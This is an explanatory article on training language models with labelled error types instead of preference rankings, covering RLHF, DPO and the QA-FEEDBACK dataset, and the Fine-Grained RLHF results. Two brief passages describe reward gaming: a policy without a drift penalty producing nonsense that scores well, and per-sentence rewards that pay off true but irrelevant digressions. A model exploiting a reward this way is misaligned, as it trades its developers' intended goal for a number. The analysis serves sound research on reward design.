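# Training language models on feedback that names the type of each error

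## What an error label says that a preference ranking does not

After training a language model to predict text, developers adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Much of that adjustment relies on human judgment, usually in the form of a preference ranking, in which a person reads two or more answers to the same request and puts the better one first. With an error label, the person instead marks the place where an answer goes wrong and names the fault, for example that a sentence is false or a clause irrelevant. Researchers have trained models on both kinds of feedback, and the case for error labels starts from the fact that a ranking records little of the annotator's judgment.

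### How rankings train a model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later systems followed the same general steps. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability the model gives to each successive token of an example answer.

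The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. To these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, which is itself a language model except that it puts out one number for a whole text. For a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, its training minimizes the pairwise loss

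$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one option depends only on the difference between two scores. If the reward model puts the winner one point ahead, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it puts the winner one point behind, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

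In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The policy usually learns from those scores through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares the reward with a separate value model's prediction and makes the tokens of answers that score above the prediction more likely. PPO also clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time.

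The policy cannot simply chase the score. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), language models often learn to put out nonsense that happens to score well. The policy therefore maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters: it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

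The same authors found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that best solves the problem above determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

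Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, giving most weight to the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The formula includes the starting model, so it already limits how far the trained model drifts from it. DPO still needs pairs of answers with a marked winner.

### The reason behind a choice

Suppose a user asks who first reached the South Pole, when, and how they travelled. Answer A reads: "Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole first, on 14 December 1911. The five men travelled on skis, and ponies pulled their sledges. Robert Scott's British party arrived about five weeks later." Answer B reads: "Roald Amundsen's party reached it first, in December 1911." B is accurate but leaves out how the party travelled. A covers all three points but gets part of the last one wrong, because Amundsen used dogs to pull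 his sledges and Scott was the one who used ponies.

An annotator who cares most about accuracy will choose B, and one who cares most about coverage will choose A. Both choices are defensible, and the reward model receives only the choice. If B wins, the cause could equally be the ponies, the length of A, or the unrequested closing sentence about Scott. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of learning from choices, because the options differ in many ways at once and a standard Bradley–Terry fit treats all the differences as equally plausible causes.

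Some preferences have causes that a developer would not want. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer wins. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, after adjusting for length. Refusing the request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. By contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF, an older dataset, tended to mark down answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues note that these correlations cannot show what caused a vote, but a reward model can still learn them.

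Overall preferences are also hard to predict. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected rankings and error labels from the same workers on paragraph-length answers. Their reward model for overall preference picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their reward model for completeness alone picked the more complete answer in 70.9%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different pairs, but the workers also agreed more often about specific faults than about which answer was better.

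### One score for a long text

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. In ordinary RLHF, the policy gets one reward for the whole response. Leaving aside the drift penalty, Wu and colleagues write this reward as the reward model's score at the final token and zero at every earlier token. If Answer A scores badly, the reward doesn't show which one of its 33 words caused the low score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many decisions produced a result.

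PPO's value model helps somewhat because it estimates after each token how well the answer is going. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the quality of these estimates is debated. GRPO, a newer algorithm, drops the value model and compares several answers to the same prompt, giving every token in an answer the same credit. DPO is no more selective. If B wins, the update pushes against all of A, including the correct date and the skis. If A wins on coverage, the update favours all of it, including the ponies.

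This problem gets worse as answers get longer. According to Zhang, a typical answer in early RLHF was about 500 tokens long. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and models that work through long tasks with tools can use several hundred thousand.

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates a total of 320,000 bits for a mathematics training run with a right-or-wrong reward, based on roughly 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each, and one bit per attempt. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the information grows with the number of tokens. An error label can also carry more information than a choice. Answer A contains 561 unbroken stretches of one or more words, so marking one can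 convey up to about nine bits, even before the annotator names the error.

This count of bits shows that richer feedback could help, but only experiments can show whether it does. Bits measure how much information a signal could convey, not how much of it is useful. Reinforcement learning from a single score has also produced very capable reasoning models, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of how it does so with so little information.

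### The five components of an error label

Now let the annotator mark Answer A instead of ranking it. A full label on the false word has five components.

| Component | Entry for Answer A |
|---|---|
| Location | the word "ponies" in the second sentence |
| Error type | factual error |
| Severity | major, because the user asked how the party travelled |
| Explanation | Scott's expedition took ponies; Amundsen's sledges had dogs |
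| Correction | "dogs" |

*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same record in a model that grades text. For each error, the model gives a location, an aspect such as accuracy, an explanation with a suggested revision, and a penalty of half a point to five points. The grade is the sum of the penalties. An answer with one four-point error therefore gets the same grade as an answer with four one-point errors, and training a policy on the grade alone would again reduce the feedback to a single number.

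Knowing where an error is helps with credit assignment, because training can then penalize "ponies", or at least its sentence, without penalizing the date. It is less clear how finely to divide the text. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) observes that most work on the problem has pursued ever denser rewards, down to the single token, with little attention to which unit of text is meaningful. Some errors have no location. Answer B is incomplete, and missing text can't be marked in the answer. For this reason, Wu and colleagues, who distinguish irrelevance, factual error and incompleteness, attach incompleteness only to whole answers.

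An error label gives the reason for a choice, which a preference ranking leaves unknown. It separates "this is false" from "this is too long", so a developer can fit one reward model to each fault and decide how much each should count. A stated reason may also rule others out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of a person who prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight does not matter to them. The weakness of error labels is that the list of types may be incomplete. If the real fault is missing, annotators pick the nearest type, and the model is trained as if that label were correct.

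A severity grade records how serious an error is, while a ranking records only which answer is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of how leaving out size can mislead. One kind of action is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. Comparisons favour the first kind because it wins 60% of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average even by the evaluator's own faulty count. With severity grades, the false word in Answer A can count for more than the stray sentence about Scott. However, people are not very consistent when they put numbers on quality, and coarse grades such as minor and major only partly solve that problem.

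Explaining an error could improve a model's other answers. A model trained on the explanation "Scott took ponies, Amundsen took dogs" might stop confusing the two expeditions elsewhere, while a penalty on one word would help less. But PPO and DPO can't use a written explanation directly, so someone has to turn it into a score or devise a training method that can use the text.

A correction is easier to use because supervised fine-tuning can take the corrected answer as its target, and DPO can take the corrected answer as the winner and the original as the loser. Here the two answers differ only in that "dogs" replaces "ponies", so there is hardly any doubt about why one won. But corrections require more effort and knowledge from the annotator, since it is easier to suspect that "ponies" is wrong than to know the right word.

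Error labels can improve a model's training only if the training method uses them. The contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers also ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts and harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used these labels to evaluate their models but did not include them in the reward model's loss.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured the difference. The researchers had a large model critique a small model's answers during training, then tested the small model without critiques. On one task, a logic puzzle about who is lying called Knights and Knaves, ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques raised the small model's accuracy from 0.06 to 0.37. When the researchers only added the critique to the prompt and let the model try again, its first answers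 reached an accuracy of 0.35, no better than without critiques. Training the model to give its revised answer straight away raised accuracy to 0.80, and training it to predict the critique raised it to 0.88.

The gains were much smaller in mathematics. In one version of the training, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 0.53 without critiques to 0.55 and 0.57 with the two methods. When Song and colleagues reduced the critiques to a statement that the answer was right or wrong, the method built on revised answers did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a critique can point to the error, explain it and suggest a fix in the same few sentences, and a human error label often combines its components in the same way. If the trained model improves, we can't tell from that alone whether the annotator's choice of "factual error" helped, or whether just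 underlining the word "ponies" would have worked as well. The experiments therefore have to establish which of the five components improve the trained model, and by how much.

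## Labelling long answers for three types of error

Wu and colleagues released their rankings and error labels in 2023 as QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of questions with paragraph-length answers. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025), which both test ways of balancing competing goals in a model, reuse its questions and the reward models trained on its labels. What Wu and colleagues counted as an error therefore still affects new results.

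The questions come from *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), an older dataset of long answers to factual questions that have more than one right answer, depending on how one reads them. One example is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", since the July Revolution of that year replaced Charles X with Louis-Philippe. A good answer names both kings and explains why there were two. The human-written answers average about 65 words.

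In ASQA, a model has to find its own sources. Wu and colleagues instead supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, so the model only has to read them and write an answer. The passages also give annotators a fixed text to check each claim against. Their dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 of the training questions and their human-written answers. T5-large is a Google model with about 770 million parameters, which was small even for 2023. The fine-tuned model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and workers labelled the errors in one answer to each question.

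### Five categories and three types

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. For each question, they saw the passages, the model's answer and a human-written reference answer from ASQA. They highlighted every faulty span in the model's answer and labelled it with one of five categories.

| Category | When it applies | Error type in training |
|---|---|---|
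| Irrelevant | The span is neither an answer nor important background | Irrelevance |
| Repetitive | The span repeats earlier text in the answer | Irrelevance |
| Inconsistent fact | The span contradicts the passages | Factual error |
| Unverifiable fact | No passage mentions the claim, and it is not common sense | Factual error |
| Incoherent | The span has a major grammatical error, makes no sense or clashes with its context | Irrelevance |

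Wu and colleagues merged the five categories into two error types, according to whether a worker needs the passages to detect the error. A worker can spot repetition by reading the answer, but has to check a date against the passages to find that it is wrong. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence therefore became one type, called "irrelevance" for short. Incoherence contributes little to this type because it makes up only about 1% of the errors.

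The factual type combines claims that the passages contradict with claims that they don't support, so it measures faithfulness to the passages. Even a correct statement counts as a factual error if no passage contains it.

Dividing the errors by whether the passages are needed to judge them was convenient for training, because a reward model for irrelevance can then work from the question and the answer alone. But the division is imperfect, because workers judged relevance partly by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer that the reward model never receives. Wu and colleagues defined important background as background that the reference answer uses.

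Incompleteness is the third error type. For each omission, workers marked the passage sentence that contained the missing information and labelled the omission as a missing answer, major missing background or minor missing background. Major background helps the reader understand the answer, while minor background is slightly off topic. The model had to include every answer in the passages, but only the background from them that also appeared in the reference answer.

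These grades are the only severity judgments in the dataset. Workers did not grade false or irrelevant spans, so naming the wrong prime minister counts the same as getting a month wrong.

### The rules applied to one answer

Wu and colleagues asked workers to keep each span as short as possible, limit it to one piece of information, and give it a single category. If several categories fitted, the worker chose the one highest in the table above. An irrelevant claim therefore counts as irrelevant whether or not it is true, and workers did not have to check it against the passages.

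One question in the dataset is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" The fine-tuned model correctly named both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him that year, but it wrote that Meighen stayed in office until 1926. In fact he lost the election of 1921 and returned only for a few months in 1926. The following answer makes the same mistake and adds an invented clause at the end:

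"Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920. Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926, and he led the Conservative Party until 1950."

Suppose that the passages and the reference answer both give July as the month of the handover, and that the reference does not mention the party leadership. A worker who follows the rules makes three labels:

- "1926" is an inconsistent fact. As evidence, the worker enters the number of the passage sentence about the 1921 election.
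- "he led the Conservative Party until 1950" is irrelevant.
- The month of the handover is major missing background. The worker enters the number of the passage sentence that gives it.

The worker then corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, without pasting in the reference. The corrected answer might read, "Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920. Arthur Meighen held the office from July 1920 to December 1921, and again in 1926."

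For training, Wu and colleagues converted the highlighted spans into labels for fixed units of text. They judged irrelevance by sub-sentence, so the clause about the party is faulty and the other two sub-sentences are fine. They judged facts by sentence, so the second sentence is faulty and the first is fine. They judged completeness for the whole answer, which in this case is incomplete.

The clause about the party is also false, because Meighen's last term as leader ended in 1942, but it is not labelled as false. The sentence still counts as factually wrong because of "1926". If the model had given Meighen's term correctly, the sentence would have had no factual label despite the false clause. Similarly, when a false claim appears twice, its second appearance counts only as repetitive.

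The rule makes sense because an irrelevant claim should be deleted whether or not it is true. Wu and colleagues also avoided the rule's worst consequence, a reward model that learns to treat unchecked claims as accurate, by leaving sentences whose only fault was irrelevance out of the factual training data.

Much of the text went unchecked for factual errors, however. In the training data, 7,379 of 15,438 sub-sentences, or 48%, contained an irrelevance error. Only 5,011 sentences had a usable label for factual accuracy, which is fewer than two per answer. A developer who would accept true digressions can't learn from these labels how often the model's digressions were false.

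### The errors that workers found

Workers labelled 76% of the spans they highlighted as irrelevance errors and 24% as factual errors. The 24% figure understates how much of the text was false because of the precedence rule. Workers also judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the passage sentences they marked as missing, 31% contained a direct answer to the question, 42% major background and 27% minor background.

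Copying probably explains part of this pattern. Wu and colleagues matched pieces of the model's text to the most similar sentences in the passages and checked 50 of the matches by hand. Over 90% were correct, which they took as a sign that the model often copied. A copied sentence is usually faithful to its source but can easily be irrelevant to the question.

The types of error would differ with another model. Wu and colleagues also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on their questions and found that its answers were mostly concise and accurate but lacked the background that explains an ambiguous question. Most labels on such answers would mark omissions. Under this scheme, omissions get a single judgment for the whole answer, so the feedback on them is no denser than an ordinary reward.

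### How agreement set the units

To measure how consistently people apply the labels, Wu and colleagues had two workers independently label each of 300 answers. The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. In the example above, one worker might mark "1926" and another "from 1920 to 1926" for the same mistake. Annotators in *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false statements in fake news, had the same difficulty, and they agreed much more often when any overlap between their spans counted as a match.

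Such differences don't matter when larger units are compared. Wu and colleagues checked whether both workers had found an error of the same type anywhere in the same unit. The workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for irrelevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of whole answers for completeness. Because of these figures, the researchers used these three units for training.

Raw percentages like these can mislead, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes the usual remedy, Cohen's kappa:

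$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Wu and colleagues give only raw agreement, but we can roughly estimate kappa from the number of errors they report. If each worker finds an error in a share $p$ of the units, the two agree by chance with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For errors of completeness, $p$ is 0.75, so chance agreement is 0.625 and kappa is $(0.85 - 0.625)/(1 - 0.625) = 0.60$.

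| Error type | Unit | Raw agreement | Share of units with the error | Chance agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Factual error | Sentence | 92% | 16–32% | 57–73% | 0.70–0.82 |
| Incompleteness | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

These estimates are approximate because they apply error rates from the wider dataset to the 300 answers that two workers labelled, and assume that both workers found errors equally often. The factual estimate is a range because the published count of sentences leaves out those with only an irrelevance error. Among the counted sentences, 32% have a factual error. If as many sentences were left out as were counted, that share would fall to 16% and kappa to 0.70.

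Workers agreed more often on completeness than on irrelevance, but after correction for chance, agreement on completeness is lower. Most answers were incomplete, so two workers would often have given the same verdict by chance. With 300 answers, the kappa for completeness could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the sample is too small to establish which of the two is higher. Agreement on facts was probably the strongest of the three.

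All three estimates are well above the agreement reported in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), where annotators gave each token one of four error types or none. Their agreement was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa. The texts and categories were different, so the size of the gap means little, but the result is consistent with the decision to avoid labelling single words.

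The reference answer may also have raised agreement about irrelevance. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that annotators agreed less about relevance, which requires interpretation, than about faults they could observe directly, such as repetition. Wu and colleagues put irrelevance and repetition into one type, so the 83% combines a harder judgment with an easier one. They also showed both workers the same reference answer and used it to define which background was important. Without it, two people would probably disagree more often about whether a remark belongs in an answer. Stelmakh and colleagues similarly warn that ASQA's annotators may have written more similar answers because they worked from a shared list of facts.

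Wu and colleagues give no agreement figure for the rankings, so it is unknown how much better workers agreed about errors. Workers had three options when comparing answers, because they could declare a tie, but only two when judging whether a unit contained an error. That difference could explain part of any gap in raw agreement.

A unit that workers label consistently is not necessarily the best one for training. Wu and colleagues report agreement for only one size of unit per error type. They do not say whether workers would have agreed as well if they had labelled factual errors by sub-sentence, which would have located each error more precisely.

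### What the labels cost

Workers took about six minutes to label and correct one answer and earned $1.65 for it on average. ASQA's annotators took about 15 minutes to write an answer from scratch, which comes to roughly $4.45 at their hourly rate of $17.80. At $1.65 per answer, the pay for labelling all 3,353 answers comes to about $5,500.

Ranking also took a worker about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65. In that time the worker compared four answers, which give six pairs, while a worker labelling errors handled only one answer. Error labels therefore cost four times as much per answer as rankings.

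The time for error labels also depended on a reference answer, which each worker had on screen and which other projects may not have. Someone had already spent about 15 minutes writing each one. Wu and colleagues say that labelling should not require a reference in practice, and that they showed it only so that their workers would interpret the questions as ASQA's annotators had. But they did not measure how long labelling takes without a reference, or how much less the workers would agree.

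Wu and colleagues also selected only 15 workers, after reviewing about 70 attempts at a five-question test, and sent them comments on their work throughout the project. The developers of a public chatbot could not expect such careful feedback from its users. Labels for a new task may need different error types and units. Wu (2024), in *Human-Centered Interactive Information Seeking*, adds that the labels must be easy to apply, and that designing them by hand takes considerable effort.

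The same 15 people supplied the error labels and the rankings, at the same price per question. If a model trained on the labels gives better answers than one trained on the rankings, the reason cannot be more skilled annotators or a larger annotation budget.

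## Training with a separate reward for each error type

Wu and colleagues used their error labels to train a policy with a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. It keeps the PPO algorithm and drift penalty of ordinary RLHF but replaces the single reward model with three, one each for irrelevance, factual errors and incompleteness. Each model assigns its reward at the end of the unit of text it scores, so the policy receives rewards throughout an answer rather than only at the last token.

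### What each reward model learns

All three reward models started from Longformer-base, a small language model designed to read long texts.

| Reward model | Input | Unit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Question and answer | Sub-sentence | +1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Factual error | Question, passages and answer | Sentence | +1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Incompleteness | Question, passages and answer | Whole answer | A score, higher for more complete answers |

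For the first two models, Wu and colleagues put a separator token before every unit and trained each model to classify the unit at that token. They labeled a sub-sentence faulty if an irrelevance span overlapped any part of it. They first discarded irrelevance spans of fewer than five words, because most of these carried little information or came from workers who were being very strict.

Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on comparisons between pairs of answers, not directly on the workers' lists of missing sentences. To make the comparisons, they first matched the sub-sentences of each worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentences in the passages. The matched sentences represented what a complete answer should contain. The researchers then sampled four new answers from the fine-tuned model, matched those to the passages in the same way, and used the matches to decide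 which answer in each pair had left out less. This gave 6,821 pairs, and training used the same pairwise loss that RLHF uses for preferences.

The method therefore uses three components of the feedback. The irrelevance and factual models pass the location and type of errors to the policy, and the completeness reward comes from the workers' corrections.

The reward models made many mistakes. On answers to the development questions, the irrelevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, so about three in ten of its rewards had the wrong sign. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Judging by the error rates in the training data, a model that always predicted "no error" would have scored about 52% on irrelevance and 68% on factual errors. The completeness model chose correctly between two answers 70.9% of the time, and the preference model did so 57.2% of the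 time.

Wu and colleagues looked at 20 mistakes by each of the first two models. All of the irrelevance model's mistakes concerned background information, and it rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. The factual model often went wrong on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them. But it caught more than 80% of the labelled factual errors in direct answers, where the policy had invented something or picked the wrong name from a passage. Those errors made up more than 80% of all the factual errors workers had labelled.

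### How the rewards add up

The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ indexes the reward models, $L_k$ is the number of units that model $k$ scores in the answer, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in its unit $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for irrelevance, 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the drift penalty from ordinary RLHF, applied to each token.

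Take this answer to the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920:

"Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, having once worked as a schoolteacher. Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926."

The answer has two sentences and three sub-sentences. The remark about teaching is true but irrelevant, and Meighen's dates are wrong. Suppose the first two reward models score all of this correctly and the completeness model scores the answer 0.2. Not counting the drift penalty, the policy receives rewards at three points.

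| Point in the answer | Irrelevance | Factual error | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "July 1920" | 0.3 × (+1) | | | 0.30 |
| After "schoolteacher" | 0.3 × (−1) | 0.5 × (+1) | | 0.20 |
| After "1926" | 0.3 × (+1) | 0.5 × (−1) | 0.3 × 0.2 | −0.14 |

The only negative total comes at the end of the sentence with the wrong dates.

The tokens inside a unit get no reward of their own, so PPO has to pass the reward back to them. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how quickly that credit fades with distance. Wu and colleagues chose 0.95 for Fine-Grained RLHF. If nothing else discounts later rewards, 36% of the credit for an unexpectedly high or low reward reaches a token 20 positions earlier, and less than 1% reaches a token 100 positions earlier. They chose 0.99 for the ordinary RLHF baseline, which needs credit to reach further back because its only reward comes at the end.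 At that setting, 37% remains after 100 tokens.

The table also reveals a weakness. The clause about teaching is irrelevant, yet the policy gets a positive reward at the end of it, because the sentence that contains it is true. The same thing happens when the digression is a sentence of its own. A sentence with only one clause gets one judgment of relevance and one of accuracy, so it can earn four amounts:

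| One-clause sentence | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | +0.2 | −0.8 |

A true but irrelevant sentence such as "Borden once worked as a schoolteacher." earns $0.5 - 0.3 = +0.2$. Adding it to an answer raises the total reward, which encourages the policy to write more than the question requires. A true digression that a comma splits into two sub-sentences earns $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, but the policy could raise that to $+0.2$ by rewording the sentence without the comma.

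The drift penalty limits this incentive. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues used, the penalty cancels a reward of 0.2 once the policy is about twice as likely as the starting model to write the sentence. This works well against digressions that the starting model would seldom have produced, but less well against sentences copied from the passages, which that model already produced often.

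### Rewarding each sentence for a single fault

Before the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues tested reward density with one kind of fault, toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that tends to provoke offensive output. The reward came from Perspective, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1.

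One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. If a sentence raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, its reward is −0.5. The sentence rewards add up to the score at the start minus the score at the end. This total differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant, so the two versions differ in when the policy receives the reward.

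| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. Sentence-level rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward, and took fewer training steps. They also left the text almost as fluent as before.

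The two versions differed in drift penalty as well as reward density. Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately, aiming for similar fluency, and ended up with a penalty of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They also found that a higher penalty leaves more toxicity, so part of the gap may come from the penalty, although the single-reward version was less fluent even with the stronger one. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the test doesn't show whether human readers would have found the texts less offensive. The continuations were also short, at most 48 tokens, or a few sentences.

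The experiment includes only one kind of fault, so it tests the effect of where the reward is placed. The results suggest that a policy learns faster when the reward arrives close to the text that caused it.

### Results in question answering

Wu and colleagues compared Fine-Grained RLHF on long answers with three other systems: the fine-tuned T5-large it started from, ordinary RLHF on the workers' rankings, and a T5-large fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. The workers who had labelled the training data then judged answers to 200 test questions.

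Answers from Fine-Grained RLHF had fewer factual errors than those from any of the other systems. Ordinary RLHF also greatly reduced factual errors, but its answers contained more irrelevant or repetitive text than the starting model's. Fine-Grained RLHF avoided this increase, but its answers were not much more relevant than the starting model's.

For example, on the question about Canada's prime minister, both reinforcement learning systems corrected the starting model's mistake about Meighen's term. Their answers were identical except that ordinary RLHF added a final sentence on the years Meighen led the Conservative Party.

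For completeness, the workers preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer in 19.5% of comparisons and the ordinary RLHF answer in 9.5%, with ties in the other 71%. That is 39 wins and 19 losses. A sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of about 0.01. Fine-Grained RLHF also did better than the model trained on all the human-written answers, 22% to 17%, but that difference could easily be chance.

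Wu and colleagues also asked which answer was better overall. Fine-Grained RLHF won 61 of the 200 comparisons (30.5%) and lost 49 (24.5%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about 29% of such experiments (exact sign test, p = 0.29), so 200 questions were too few to show which method was better.

The overall comparison deserves more weight than its uncertain result might suggest, because workers choosing the better answer make the same kind of judgment that ordinary RLHF was trained on. Fine-Grained RLHF still did at least about as well in that comparison. It also made fewer of the errors it was trained to avoid, though it had an advantage there because workers counted irrelevant clauses and false sentences using the same definitions that shaped its rewards.

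The reward models' scores follow the same order. The first two columns give the share of units in the test answers that the reward models classified as error-free. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with the human-written reference.

| System | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
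| Fine-tuned on all human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Fine-Grained RLHF has a built-in advantage on these scores because it was trained against the reward models that produced them. ROUGE does not depend on the reward models, and the two kinds of RLHF score almost the same on it.

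### Changing the weights

Wu and colleagues tested how the weights affect the answers by trying three values for the irrelevance weight while keeping the weights for factual errors and completeness fixed. The second column of the table below shows the result of applying their formula to a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence.

| Setting and irrelevance weight | Reward for a true digression | Average length in tokens | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
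|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 0.4 | +0.1 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| Medium, 0.3 | +0.2 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| Long, 0.2 | +0.3 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

The answers get longer when the reward penalizes digressions less. The researchers read 30 random examples and found that 24 followed the pattern in the scores: answers from the short setting were more relevant but less factual and less complete than those from the long setting.

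Longer answers contain a larger share of accurate sentences. Wu and colleagues observed that answers in the long setting draw heavily on the passages, and copied sentences are usually faithful to them. If an answer has four sentences and one is false, 75% of its sentences are accurate. Adding an accurate copied sentence raises the figure to 80% without removing the false one.

The comparison with ordinary RLHF also depends heavily on the weights. Fine-Grained RLHF scores worse than ordinary RLHF on accuracy and completeness under the short setting, and worse on relevance under the long setting. Only the medium setting, which the researchers chose after searching many combinations of weights, scores better on all three.

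### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues then trained the policy three more times, each time leaving out one reward model. These results come from the development questions, so they differ slightly from the test results above.

| Rewards in training | Average length in tokens | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 |
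| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 |
| Without irrelevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 |
| Without factual error | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 |

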